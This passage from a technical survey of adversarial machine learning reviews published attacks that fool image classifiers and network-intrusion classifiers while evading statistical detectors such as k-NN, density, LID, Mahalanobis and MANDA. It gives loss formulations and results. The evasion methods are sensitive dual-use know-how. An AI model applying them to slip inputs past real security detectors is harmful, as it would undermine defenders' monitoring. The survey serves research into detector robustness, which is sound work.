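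Sabour and colleagues then tested whether the altered images were unusual among their new neighbours. For each altered image, they compared its three nearest training images in feature space, excluding the guide, with the guide's own three nearest. On CaffeNet, all three matched in 71% of cases and at least two matched in 95%. Across six networks, all three matched in 71% to 91% of cases.

They also ranked each altered image among the training images of the guide's class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours. The median difference in rank between an altered image and its guide was between 1 and 6 percentile points, depending on the network. A detector using this score would therefore usually treat the two alike, although the largest difference on CaffeNet was 65 points.

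Two further tests looked at the shape of the data around the guide. In one, they fitted a Gaussian to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, centred it on the guide, and compared the likelihood of the altered image with that of other real images nearby. The other measured whether the neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$ lie in the same directions from a point $z$ as they do from the guide:

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\langle x_i - z,\ x_i - g\rangle}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|}$$

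Each term is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so the maximum is 1. If the neighbours surround the guide evenly, they lie in every direction from it but in nearly the same direction from a distant point, so the average for that point falls towards 0. The altered images passed both tests, with results like those of real images from the guide's neighbourhood.

Both tests measure everything relative to the guide, and the attack had already pulled the image towards it, so this result isn't independent evidence that the features are typical of real photographs. But an attacker doesn't need them to be typical in every respect. If the guide passes a distance detector by some margin, an image whose features are close enough to the guide's will pass too.

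### Adding the score to the attack

An attacker who knows which score the detector uses doesn't need a guide. They can add the score to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\min_{x'}\ L(x') + \lambda\, s(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, $s$ is the distance score, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. With $\lambda = 0$ the attack is oblivious. If $\lambda$ is too large, the result looks ordinary but no longer fools the classifier. The attacker can try several values and keep any result that both fools the classifier and looks ordinary. A common variant replaces $s(x')$ with $\max(s(x') - \tau, 0)$, so the penalty disappears once the score is below the threshold $\tau$.

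The attack uses gradient descent, so it requires the gradient of the score with respect to the image. For most distance scores this is easy to compute. The gradient of the k-NN distance with respect to the features points directly away from the $k$-th neighbour, so a step against it moves the features straight towards that neighbour. Backpropagation then converts this step into changes to the pixels. The $k$-th neighbour can change during the descent, but the distance doesn't jump when it does. Mahalanobis distance and the distance to a cluster centre are just as easy to differentiate.

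A count of neighbours' labels is harder to attack this way. Moving an image slightly usually leaves its list of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient of the count is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The count changes only in jumps, when one neighbour replaces another.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, solved this by replacing the jump with a smooth slope. A stored image $x_i$ counts as a neighbour at layer $\ell$ if its distance from the input is at most some radius $\eta_\ell$. They used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to approximate this rule:

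$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\ell} w_i\, \sigma\big(\|\phi_\ell(x_i) - \phi_\ell(x')\| - \eta_\ell\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-au}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 if $x_i$ belongs to the class the attacker wants and −1 otherwise, so the attack pulls some stored images inside the radius and pushes others out. The constant $a$ sets how steep the curve is. Sitawarin and Wagner used $a = 4$, which gives these values for a radius of 1:

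| Distance to stored image | Hard rule (0 = neighbour) | Smooth value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The slope is steepest at the radius, so the attack concentrates on stored images that are close to becoming neighbours. To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner fixed the radius in advance at the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour, instead of searching for the neighbours again after every step. They also considered only the 75 images of the wanted class that were closest to the input at the first layer.

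### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors under attack

They used this method on MNIST to attack Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, Papernot and McDaniel's defence that checks neighbours' labels at every layer. For comparison, they also ran Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack, which uses Sabour and colleagues' method to copy a guide's features at the first layer. The last two columns are averages over successful attacks, except in the first row.

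| Attack | Accuracy | $L_2$ size of change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – | 0.66 |
| Guide's features, $L_\infty$ budget 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed count, $L_\infty$ budget 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide's features, similar $L_2$ size | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smoothed count, similar $L_2$ size | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At the same $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the new attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, while the older one left it at 88.9%. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that copying one guide at the first layer is too strict a goal, because the attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours, whichever they are, to have the right label. However, the budget is twice what Yang and colleagues list as typical for MNIST, and some of the altered digits are ambiguous even to a person, such as a 4 whose closed top makes it resemble a 9.

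The method's main defence was meant to be credibility, which falls when an input's neighbours disagree with its label. Most of the attacks had credibility below 0.1, but rejecting every input below that value reduces accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and still lets 28% of the attacks through. With a budget of 0.3, 43% pass. The attack did not optimise for credibility, so these figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve. In the table, the smoothed attack with an $L_2$ limit reached an average credibility of 0.38, more than half the average for unaltered digits.

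An example digit from Sitawarin and Wagner, a 6 altered to be classified as a 5, helps to explain why credibility still caught many attacks. Most of its neighbours at the first layer are still 6s, but by the last layer nearly all are 5s. The disagreement at the first layer lowers the credibility.

They also attacked a plain nearest-neighbour vote on raw pixels. They needed an average $L_2$ change of 6.57 to reduce its accuracy to 9.9%, about three times the 2.16 that fooled Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on every digit. But in their other paper from that year, an average change of only 3.14 was enough to fool a nearest-neighbour vote on pixels, so a defence that looks strong against one attack may look much weaker against another.

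### The density detector

Feinman's density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against an oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had the higher density 80% of the time. The detector flags low densities, so no threshold could make it work. It measures an image's density only within the class the network predicts, and the attack had moved the image to a part of the wrong class that was denser than the original image's surroundings in the correct class.

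On MNIST the detector did catch the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a term to the loss. If $\mathrm{KDE}(x')$ is the estimated density, the extra term is

$$\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\ 0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The term vanishes once the altered image has a higher density than half of them.

The logarithm is important because the density varies over many orders of magnitude. With a small bandwidth $\sigma$, the nearest training image dominates the density, and if its distance is $d$, then

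$$-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') \approx \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2} + \log |X_t|$$

with $|X_t|$ the number of training images in the predicted class. The second part is constant, so the attack is in effect reducing the squared distance to the nearest training image of the wrong class. Without the logarithm, the density and its gradient would both be almost zero far from the data, and gradient descent would have nothing to follow.

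The attack ran in two phases. The first produced an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually flagged, and the second modified that image until it passed. The attack worked, but on MNIST the average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong with the digit. The detector gave no protection on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner separately attacked Feinman's second signal, the network's uncertainty when random units are switched off. They first added the measured uncertainty to the loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. Then they drew several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that they all misclassified. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times as large as before, but it was still invisible.

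### The dimensionality detector

Ma and colleagues, who designed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector, tried an adaptive attack on it themselves, but the attack failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated LID by attacking only the classifier and searching for inputs it misclassified with high confidence rather than by a small margin.

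Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, called $\kappa$. Write $Z_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ for the label the attacker wants. The loss is

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling once the wanted class is ahead, so the image stays close to the decision boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the loss keeps falling until the wanted class leads by 20. Athalye and colleagues found that LID could not detect such high-confidence images, and they report 5% accuracy for the defence on CIFAR-10 within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

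*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) tested the same weakness in more detail. On CIFAR-10, with the attacks' confidence setting $\kappa$ at 0, the detector caught about 89% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 42% of those from its variant EAD. Detection tended to drop sharply as $\kappa$ rose to 20 and 30, in most settings to below 50% on CIFAR-10 and around 35–60% on MNIST, even though the detector had trained on the same attack at the same confidence. Training the detector on images at five confidence levels made detection worse, with rates below 45% for every attack.

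A plausible reason is that an image near the boundary lies between two classes, at similar distances from many training images, which raises LID. An image that the classifier mislabels with more confidence lies further inside the wrong class, where the neighbours are arranged more normally. If so, the detector had learned to recognise images near the boundary, where one kind of attack stops.

In 2025, Razmjoo and colleagues still described the LID detector as performing strongly against white-box attacks. Those attacks had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector, and the detector does not perform strongly even against them when the attacker requires high-confidence misclassifications.

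### Matching every layer at once

Copying features at one layer may leave traces at the others. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) measured this on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. When they made the features of a set of adversarial images resemble those of normal images at the fifth layer, a test on batches of 100 images flagged 3% of batches at that layer but 100% at the fourteenth.

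This problem is hard to avoid with a single guide image. Kaya and colleagues ranked pictures of horses by their distance from each picture of a ship at different layers. The rankings at layers 2 and 5 had a correlation of 0.77, but those at layers 2 and 14 had a correlation of only 0.16. A horse that is close to a given ship at one layer may therefore be far from it at another, and an attack that turns the ship's features into that horse's at both layers has to meet two rather different requirements.

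Their statistical indistinguishability attack drops the single guide. It alters 250 images together and asks only that their features, taken as a group, have the same distribution as those of a group of ordinary images with the labels the attacker wants. To compare two groups, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a similarity between two images at layer $i$,

$$k_i(x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(z)\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

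and takes the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages should be nearly equal and the result is close to zero.

The full attack then minimises

$$\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i(G, X') + \sum_{x' \in X'} L(x')$$

where $X'$ is the group of altered images, $G$ is the group of ordinary ones, $N$ is the number of layers, and $L$ is the classification loss. This is the general form again, with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$ and a separate penalty for each layer. With $\gamma = 1$, every altered image got the attacker's label, and with $\gamma = 32$, 97% did. At $\gamma = 128$ the penalty dominated and success dropped to 58%. An altered image can resemble different ordinary images at different layers, which removes the conflict between ships and horses.

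Kaya and colleagues designed the attack against tests on batches, but also tried it on four detectors that judge one image at a time, without adapting it to any of them. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates below 20%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baseline is an oblivious PGD attack.

| Detector | What it measures | PGD | Indistinguishability attack |
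|---|---|---|---|
| Density artifacts | Density of last-layer features | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | Likelihood under Gaussian mixtures | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| The odds are odd | Stability of outputs under noise | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours at every layer | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The density detector fell almost to chance. The result for the neighbour-based detector, JTLA, is less clear because it lost only 0.02 but was already poor against PGD. It scored above 0.9 against DDN, an attack that limits the $L_2$ size of the change, so its results depended heavily on the attack even when the attacker did not try to evade it.

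The extra computation is modest. Crafting 1,000 images for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took ten minutes on a commodity graphics processor, compared with a minute and a half for PGD. Most of the difference comes from running 200 steps instead of 50.

### Unrecognisable images with ordinary features

All the attacks described so far make small changes that alter the label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large changes that keep the label but make the picture unrecognisable to people. The attacker starts from a correctly classified image and changes it in steps that lower the loss for the correct label. If a step brings the image within a set $L_2$ distance of the original, the attacker pushes it back out. The result can be a patch of coloured noise that the network still labels "ship" with a confidence near 1.

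Five volunteers looked at such images, made from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. They recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures, which are small and blurry, and 88% of those with a change of $L_2$ size 2.5. At size 12, they recognised 9% and answered "cannot tell" 78% of the time. For comparison, a standard $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of at most 1.74.

Such images lie very far off the data manifold, so they are a good test of whether distances between features can reveal off-manifold inputs. Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered images. A Mahalanobis detector on the penultimate features flagged all of them, even at an $L_2$ size of 1.

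Then Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss, with weight $\lambda$, and kept the $L_2$ size at about 12. He tested the results on the detector under attack and on a second one fitted to different images:

| λ | Keeps the label | Flagged by attacked detector | Flagged by second detector | Flagged for low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
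| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

At $\lambda = 0.001$ the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Such a small weight can have a large effect because the size of the penalty also depends on the units of the score. A ResNet-18 usually has 512 penultimate features, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary image is then typically around 512. If the detector uses squared distance, even an ordinary score multiplied by 0.001 adds about 0.5 to the loss, and an outlier adds more. A label predicted with 99% confidence adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore dominates the loss at this weight, so minimising the loss strongly favours lowering the distance.

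A k-NN detector that compares the directions of feature vectors did worse and never flagged the altered images, even before Borji adapted the attack. This may be because lowering the loss for the correct label points the features firmly in that class's direction and makes the vector unusually long. The extra length would affect the Mahalanobis distance on raw features but not the k-NN score.

Borji also attacked Mahalanobis detectors that use a separate covariance matrix for each class, and detectors at two layers. An attack on both layers together reduced detection to zero for all of them. The version with separate matrices had looked robust, but only because its threshold came from the same images as its covariance matrices. Its real false-positive rate was 77%, so it flagged most images, adversarial or not.

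The study is small. One author ran it, the classifiers in the adaptive tests are small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the five volunteers gave 260 usable answers, with only 12 to 23 for each size of altered image. The volunteers judged only the unadapted images, though it is reasonable to assume that adapted images of the same size are as hard to recognise. Even the initial success of Mahalanobis distance depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another, it flagged only 43–50% of the unadapted images.

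### What the attacker needs to know

Two of the experiments suggest that keeping the reference set secret gives little protection against these attacks. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training data and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker estimated the density from that 5%, and the resulting images passed the defender's detector with no increase in the size of the change. Borji's second detector, fitted to images the attack hadn't used, was no harder to evade than the first. This is expected, because two large samples of the same data have nearly the same means, covariances and dense regions.

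Keeping the network secret helps more, because the attack needs the network to compute the features. When Sabour and colleagues ran their altered images through other networks, 54% were misclassified, but usually not as the guide's class, so the match in features evidently doesn't transfer between networks.

Kaya and colleagues found something similar when they crafted images on one ResNet-50 and tried them on a second that they treated as unknown. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and a batch test's detection rate at the most revealing layer rose from 3% to 84%. The detection rate for PGD images was 100%, so some of their images' ability to evade detection did transfer. On a VGG-16, an older and differently built network, only 24% of their images succeeded.

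It is doubtful how much a defender can rely on this. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test of a defence should assume that the attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can send it queries. Such an attacker could train a substitute network, use it to make adversarial inputs, and check which of them work on the real system. If the defender builds the detector on a publicly available network, the attacker already has the features.

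### Outliers altered to look ordinary

An attacker can also start with a real outlier and alter it until the detector accepts it. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) made small changes to pictures unrelated to a classifier's ten CIFAR-10 classes so that the classifier confidently assigned them a chosen class.

They tested two detectors, neither of which measures distance. ODIN rejects inputs on which the network has low confidence, after adjusting the input and the outputs to separate outliers more clearly. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns during training to give all classes equal probability on synthetic outliers. Both thresholds accepted 95% of ordinary images. ODIN had caught more than 78% of every collection of outliers before any alteration. These are the shares of altered outliers that each detector missed, for two $L_\infty$ budgets:

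| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

At the larger budget, ODIN missed nearly all the altered inputs except noise, and with a different network it missed nearly all the altered noise too. The attack needed no term in its objective for the detector, because an ordinary targeted attack is already designed to make the network confident, and these detectors use high confidence as the sign of an ordinary input.

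The calibrated classifier did better, missing fewer than half the images. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that its gradients gave the attack little useful information, because the miss rate didn't come close to 100% even when the attack could change an image without limit. If they are right, a different kind of attack might work better, as it did against several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

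Starting from an outlier can also make the attack easier. Sehwag and colleagues took a network trained to resist adversarial images and tried to make it assign randomly chosen labels, using perturbations of at most 8/255. They succeeded with 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of noise images, presumably because the network had never trained on anything resembling the ImageNet or noise images. Adding 5,000 ImageNet images to the training data as an extra "background" class lowered the success rate on ImageNet to 7.4% and gave some protection against other outliers.

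A distance detector might still have caught some of these images, because a confident label doesn't guarantee ordinary features. Kaya and colleagues partly addressed this by matching the features directly. They altered SVHN pictures of house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel value, so that the pictures' features followed the distribution of CIFAR-10 features at every layer. They attacked ReAct, a detector that caps unusually strong activations in the penultimate layer and then scores the network's outputs. With its threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ReAct accepted 19% of the unaltered house numbers and 95% of the altered ones. ReAct doesn't use distances, but the attack removed the differences in features that a distance score depends on, so a distance detector would probably have done little better.

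## Attacks confined to realistic inputs

Unlike a feature-matching attack, an on-manifold attack has to keep the input itself realistic. The clearest results come from artificial data, where the manifold is known.

### Errors on a sphere

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their main network, which had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 10 million random test points from each sphere.

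The attack moves a point only along its own sphere, but it still found mistakes. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. So although misclassified points were extremely rare, a typical point was likely to be much closer to one than to any other data point. In repeat experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes.

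They also proved a limit on how far away the mistakes can be. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a network misclassifies. The mistakes are farthest from a random point, on average, when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to the equator. If the sphere has radius 1 and $n$ dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A cap that contains a share $\mu$ of the surface therefore has to reach down to a height of about

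$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A typical point is near the equator, so this height is also roughly its distance from the cap.

For an error rate of one in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6}) \approx -4.75$ and $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, which gives a distance of about 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The same formula shows how slowly accuracy pushes the mistakes away:

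| Share of the sphere misclassified | Largest average distance to a mistake, n = 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10²¹ | 0.43 |

The limit holds for any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the mistakes were about as far away as the formula allows.

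On-manifold mistakes can be avoided, though. One of the designs had an ellipsoidal decision boundary, which suits this problem, and with unlimited training data it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that set the ellipsoid's shape were wrong, and adversarial points existed.

### What distance can and cannot show on the spheres

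Gilmer and colleagues did not test a detector, but we can use symmetry to work out how a k-NN score would perform. Suppose the reference set is a fresh random sample from the two spheres that the attacker hasn't seen. The sampled points are equally likely to lie in any direction, so every point on the inner sphere has the same chance of scoring above a given threshold. Averaged over possible reference sets, the detector will therefore flag misclassified points on that sphere exactly as often as correctly classified ones. The argument is weaker if the reference set is also the training set, because a network's mistakes may be more common far from its training points.

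An appendix to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows how an attacker can construct such a point by hand. The classifier uses only some of the coordinates and classifies a point by the length of that part. Suppose it uses half of the 500. For a typical point on the outer sphere, each half has length 0.92. On the inner sphere, each is about 0.71, so a sensible cut-off is 0.81. The attacker shrinks the half the classifier uses to just under 0.81 and stretches the other to 1.01, which keeps the total length at 1.3. The point has moved by only 0.14 and is still exactly on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. This classifier would be wrong on only about 3 in 10,000 random points from the outer sphere.

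Distances between points on the same spheres can still identify the right class, even when they can't show that someone has tampered with the input. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) proposes linking every pair of points closer than a threshold. With radii of 1 and 1.3, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one group and leaves the outer points isolated. The paper argues that a classifier based on these links makes almost no errors, even on adversarial points.

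### Searching a generative model

For real pictures, attackers need a substitute for the manifold, and they usually use a generative model. Its generator, or decoder, turns a short list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. Once it has learned to produce realistic pictures, the attack goes like this:

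1. Choose a latent code, either at random or by encoding a real picture.
2. Generate the picture and run it through the target classifier.
3. Work out how each number in the code affects the classifier's loss, and change the code in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Repeat until the classifier is wrong, keeping the code within the range for which the generator gives realistic pictures.

The changes to the pixels can be large because the procedure doesn't limit them directly. In 2018, Yang Song and colleagues used a GAN to make adversarial pictures without starting from a real image. The same year, Zhengli Zhao and two colleagues sampled latent codes at random instead of following gradients.

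Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, started from real images. With $\mathrm{enc}$ for the encoder, $\mathrm{dec}$ for the decoder and $f$ for the classifier, their attack solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x) + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

The learned generators used a code of ten numbers. The budget of 0.3 applies to those numbers, while an $L_\infty$ attack on a 28 × 28 picture can change 784 pixel values.

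They also built a data set, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. This program serves as the decoder, so every picture it produces is on the manifold. They had to train generators for the handwritten digits of EMNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and the celebrity portraits of CelebA.

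The on-manifold attacks changed the pictures in meaningful ways. On FONTS they moved or turned the letter, and on the other datasets they made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary attacks on the same pictures added what looked like random noise. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones.

### How ordinary attacks leave the manifold

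Stutz and colleagues tested whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold by looking for the picture on the manifold closest to each altered picture. On FONTS, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and adjusted only the shift, shear, scale and rotation. The closest picture was almost always the original, so the altered picture was about as far from the manifold as from the original, and the attack had moved it almost at right angles to the manifold.

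On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and measured the distance to that space. Attacks confined to the generator's output again stayed closer to the approximate manifold than ordinary attacks did.

They explain the right angle by the low loss of a trained network. If a network has learned its task well, its loss is close to zero at every point of the manifold near a given picture. Moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss, so the direction in which the loss grows fastest must be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They prove this for a loss that is exactly constant on the manifold.

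However, random noise would give nearly the same result, as with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles in high codimension. Near any FONTS picture, the adjustable part of the manifold has six dimensions out of 784. A random change has about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to those six, and about 97% perpendicular to the 50 directions used for EMNIST.

The finding also doesn't provide a detector. Stutz and colleagues used both the altered picture and its original in the EMNIST measurement, and they point out that a defender can't do the same because they have only the altered one. They used the 50 neighbours only to approximate the manifold and didn't compute a k-NN score.

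### Whether on-manifold attacks are ordinary errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes on new data that a test set is meant to measure. Their definition requires that the most probable true label of the altered picture is still the original one. The classifier is therefore mislabelling a picture that could have come from the ordinary data.

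To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced test error. The reduction was large on FONTS, especially with few training images, smaller on EMNIST, and smallest on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate.

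The argument holds in principle when the manifold is known. If a network misclassifies a point on the manifold by a clear margin, it also misclassifies a small patch of the manifold around that point, and some ordinary inputs will eventually fall in that patch. A network that makes no errors on ordinary data, such as the ellipsoid network with unlimited data, therefore has no on-manifold adversarial examples apart from borderline cases.

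But the spheres show that a low test error offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one misclassified input nearby. In 500 dimensions, reducing a network's error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 can raise the average distance to an error only from 0.10 to 0.17. On-manifold adversarial examples may be ordinary errors, but a test set of realistic size could miss all of them.

The evidence from real pictures is also weaker than the evidence from FONTS. On Fashion-MNIST the link between test error and attack success was less clear, and Stutz and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures weren't close enough to real errors. On CelebA they found the expected link even though most of the generated faces weren't very realistic. They count this as support, but if unrealistic pictures show the same trend, the trend can't be good evidence that the pictures lie on the manifold.

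A large enough change to a latent code can also turn a 5 into a real 6, so the original label no longer applies and a classifier that answers "6" is right. They tried to prevent this by training a separate generator for each class. When they used one generator for all classes, some of the altered digits did change class.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether better accuracy makes a classifier more robust. On the spheres, the nearest error moves further away only if the classifier makes fewer errors. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, robustness to ordinary attacks didn't depend on test error, probably because most of these attacks exploit errors off the manifold, which test error doesn't measure.

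Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was on average only 1.3 from a digit. The network's errors could therefore be about five times as far away without any improvement in accuracy, so the limit for spheres doesn't explain why this network is so easy to fool.

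### Diffusion models and network traffic

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce data by removing noise. During training, the modeller takes a real example $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at each step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise added at step $t$. After enough steps only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. An attacker can exploit this by adding noise to a real example and using the network to remove it. After each denoising step, the attacker slightly changes the partly restored example in a direction that increases the target model's loss. The next denoising step then moves the example back towards ordinary data.

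*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to intrusion detection, where mimicry attacks began. Each input was a list of 39 to 78 statistics about a network connection, such as the length of the shortest packet or the average time between packets. A neural network labelled each connection benign or malicious.

Many of these statistics depend on one another. For example, a connection's average gap cannot exceed its maximum gap. To avoid such contradictions, the attack changed only the statistics that were not strongly correlated with others, which numbered 16, 27 or 30 depending on the data set. It found these by clustering the statistics, using the distance $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ for two statistics with correlation $r$. A weakness of this measure is that it gives two statistics with a correlation of −1 the largest possible distance, 2, even though each determines the other.

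They tested Feinman's density detector and MANDA, which looks for connections that lie close to the decision boundary or whose classifier label differs from the label implied by the manifold of known data. The table gives each detector's AUROC for an ordinary PGD attack and for the diffusion attack with PGD nudges, both against a classifier with one hidden layer.

| Data | Density, PGD | Density, diffusion | MANDA, PGD | MANDA, diffusion |
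|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The density detector fell to chance or close to it on two of the three data sets. MANDA held up better. Its largest drop, from 0.92 to 0.66, was on a classifier with five hidden layers, and in one setting it did slightly better against the diffusion attack than against the ordinary one.

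These figures overstate the threat, because the classifier still labelled 59% to 97% of the generated connections correctly across all the tests. Under the ordinary attacks, its accuracy was often below 20%. The denoising steps probably undid much of the attack. A detector has little reason to flag a connection that is close to ordinary data and correctly labelled, but that connection still counts as a missed attack in the AUROC. A joint success rate like the one Malinin and Gales proposed, which counts only attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector, would be more informative.

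The main result has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues report a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than the baseline attacks achieved. They define success as the relative loss of accuracy after MANDA has filtered the traffic. In the test that produced this figure, the classifier alone labelled 97.4% of the altered connections correctly, and accuracy fell to 64.4% only after filtering. Most of the loss therefore came from the filter rather than from connections that fooled the classifier. Disrupting a filter can help an attacker, but it is different from getting past the filter undetected.

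As evidence of realism, Kumar and colleagues also compared the generated traffic as a whole with the original traffic. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Kaya and colleagues minimised in their attack, was lower for the diffusion attack than for the ordinary attack in every test. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another, was usually lower too, but in one test on CICDDoS2019 it was 0.10 for the diffusion attack and 0.04 for ordinary PGD. Both measures compare whole groups, so they can be low even when some connections lie far from all the others.

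None of the studies of realistic inputs described here reports a k-NN outlier score for its attacks. The closest measure is Feinman's density, and its failure suggests that a k-NN score would do badly on the same features, but nobody has confirmed this for the generated traffic. The attack in these experiments also edits the statistics directly, whereas a real attacker would have to send packets that produce them.

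### False pictures for a driving agent

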